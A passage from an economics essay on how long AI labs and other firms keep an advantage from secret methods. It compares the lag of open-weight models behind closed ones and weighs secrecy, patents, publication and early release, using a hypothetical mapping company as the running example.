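| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | Best at each time | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train models to do well on those tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public tests but by 8–10 months on tests with private questions.

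These lags are short for labs with so much less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold improvement in algorithms, that increases effective computation about 15-fold a year. A lab with equally good algorithms but a tenth of the computing power would therefore be about ten months behind. Most of the measured lags are shorter, which seems to support Buck's view that the leaders' methods aren't much better.

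But there are other explanations. Open-weight developers may use more than a tenth as much computation for their main training runs, even if their total budgets are much smaller. As Buck acknowledges, many also use distillation, so their algorithms are further behind than the lag in ability suggests.

The lag also starts from a model's public release, but a lab may have had the method for much longer, as OpenAI did before it released o1. And test scores don't show what a model cost to train, so two labs could score the same on every test while one spends twice as much.

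Even the developers of open-weight models keep secrets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

A three-month lead can also be very profitable. If it brings a large AI company an extra $100 million a month, it is worth $300 million, far more than the mapping company's 36-month lead. Interconnects points out that many people still pay for the most intelligent model and the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The lead is worth less on tasks that open-weight models can already do. According to Mozilla, both open-weight and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and the best open-weight model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one.

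### Secrecy, patents, publication or a faster release?

Secrecy suits methods that leave no trace in the product, such as a cheaper way to run a company's servers. A rival may never learn that the method exists, so the secret could last for years even if an agent could rebuild it in a week. But security measures slow the company's own research, and outsiders can't improve a method they haven't seen.

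A patent makes more sense for a method that rivals could easily rediscover but couldn't use without the owner noticing. The method also has to stay useful long enough to justify the cost and disclosure of a patent. Surveys have found that companies often avoid patents because rivals can find ways around them and learn from what they reveal. Coding agents could help rivals do both.

Publishing a method gives up the lead, but it can attract skilled researchers and let others improve the work. It can also prevent a rival from patenting the same idea. Gidney favoured open publication for Google's quantum circuit because he expected the secret to be short-lived. A company loses least by publishing a method that rivals will soon have anyway. If the mapping company expects a rival to match its method in a month, publishing it now costs only $1 million in lost profit.

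The company could also bring forward the release of a product that uses the method, and use its lead to win customers. The cost of a delay depends on what its rivals are doing. If a rival is already working on the same idea and will have it in six months, each month of delay costs the mapping company $1 million of a possible $6 million. If rivals would start work only after seeing the product, a delay postpones the profit but doesn't shorten the lead.

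It can be hard to tell which of these is true, as OpenAI's reasoning models show. Other labs released their own reasoning models only after o1 came out, which suggests its release prompted them. But Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic may already have been working on something similar, and OpenAI's lead was smaller than it looked.

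A company can combine these choices. It could release a product quickly, keep the method on its own servers, and publish the details once rivals have caught up.

### What gains value as methods lose it

If coding agents make good methods easier to find, the resources needed to use them become more important. For AI developers, that mainly means computing power, which they need to test ideas, train large models and serve customers. Epoch AI expects computing power to become a bigger advantage as labs use AI in their research, because labs with more chips can run more automated researchers.

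Data can also be harder to copy than a method. A rival's agent might rebuild the mapping company's route planner, but it couldn't reproduce years of data on how fast traffic moves on each road. The company collects new records every day from people using its planner, so more customers give it better data. AI companies may gain in a similar way. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback.

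A delivery firm that has connected its vans and warehouses to the mapping company's planner may stay even when a rival's planner is just as fast, because switching would take months of work. The extra profit may therefore shrink gradually after a rival catches up. But agents could make switching easier by rewriting the software that connects a customer to its supplier.

A company that can't keep any method secret for long can still stay ahead by finding new ones quickly. Suppose the mapping company finds a better method every six months, and each earns an extra $1 million a month until a rival matches it six months later. Over 36 months, the six methods bring in $36 million, as much as the single secret used to. They cost $2 million each to find, or $12 million in total, compared with $10 million for the original. The company's profit is therefore only $2 million lower than before, but it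 has to keep finding a new method every six months.
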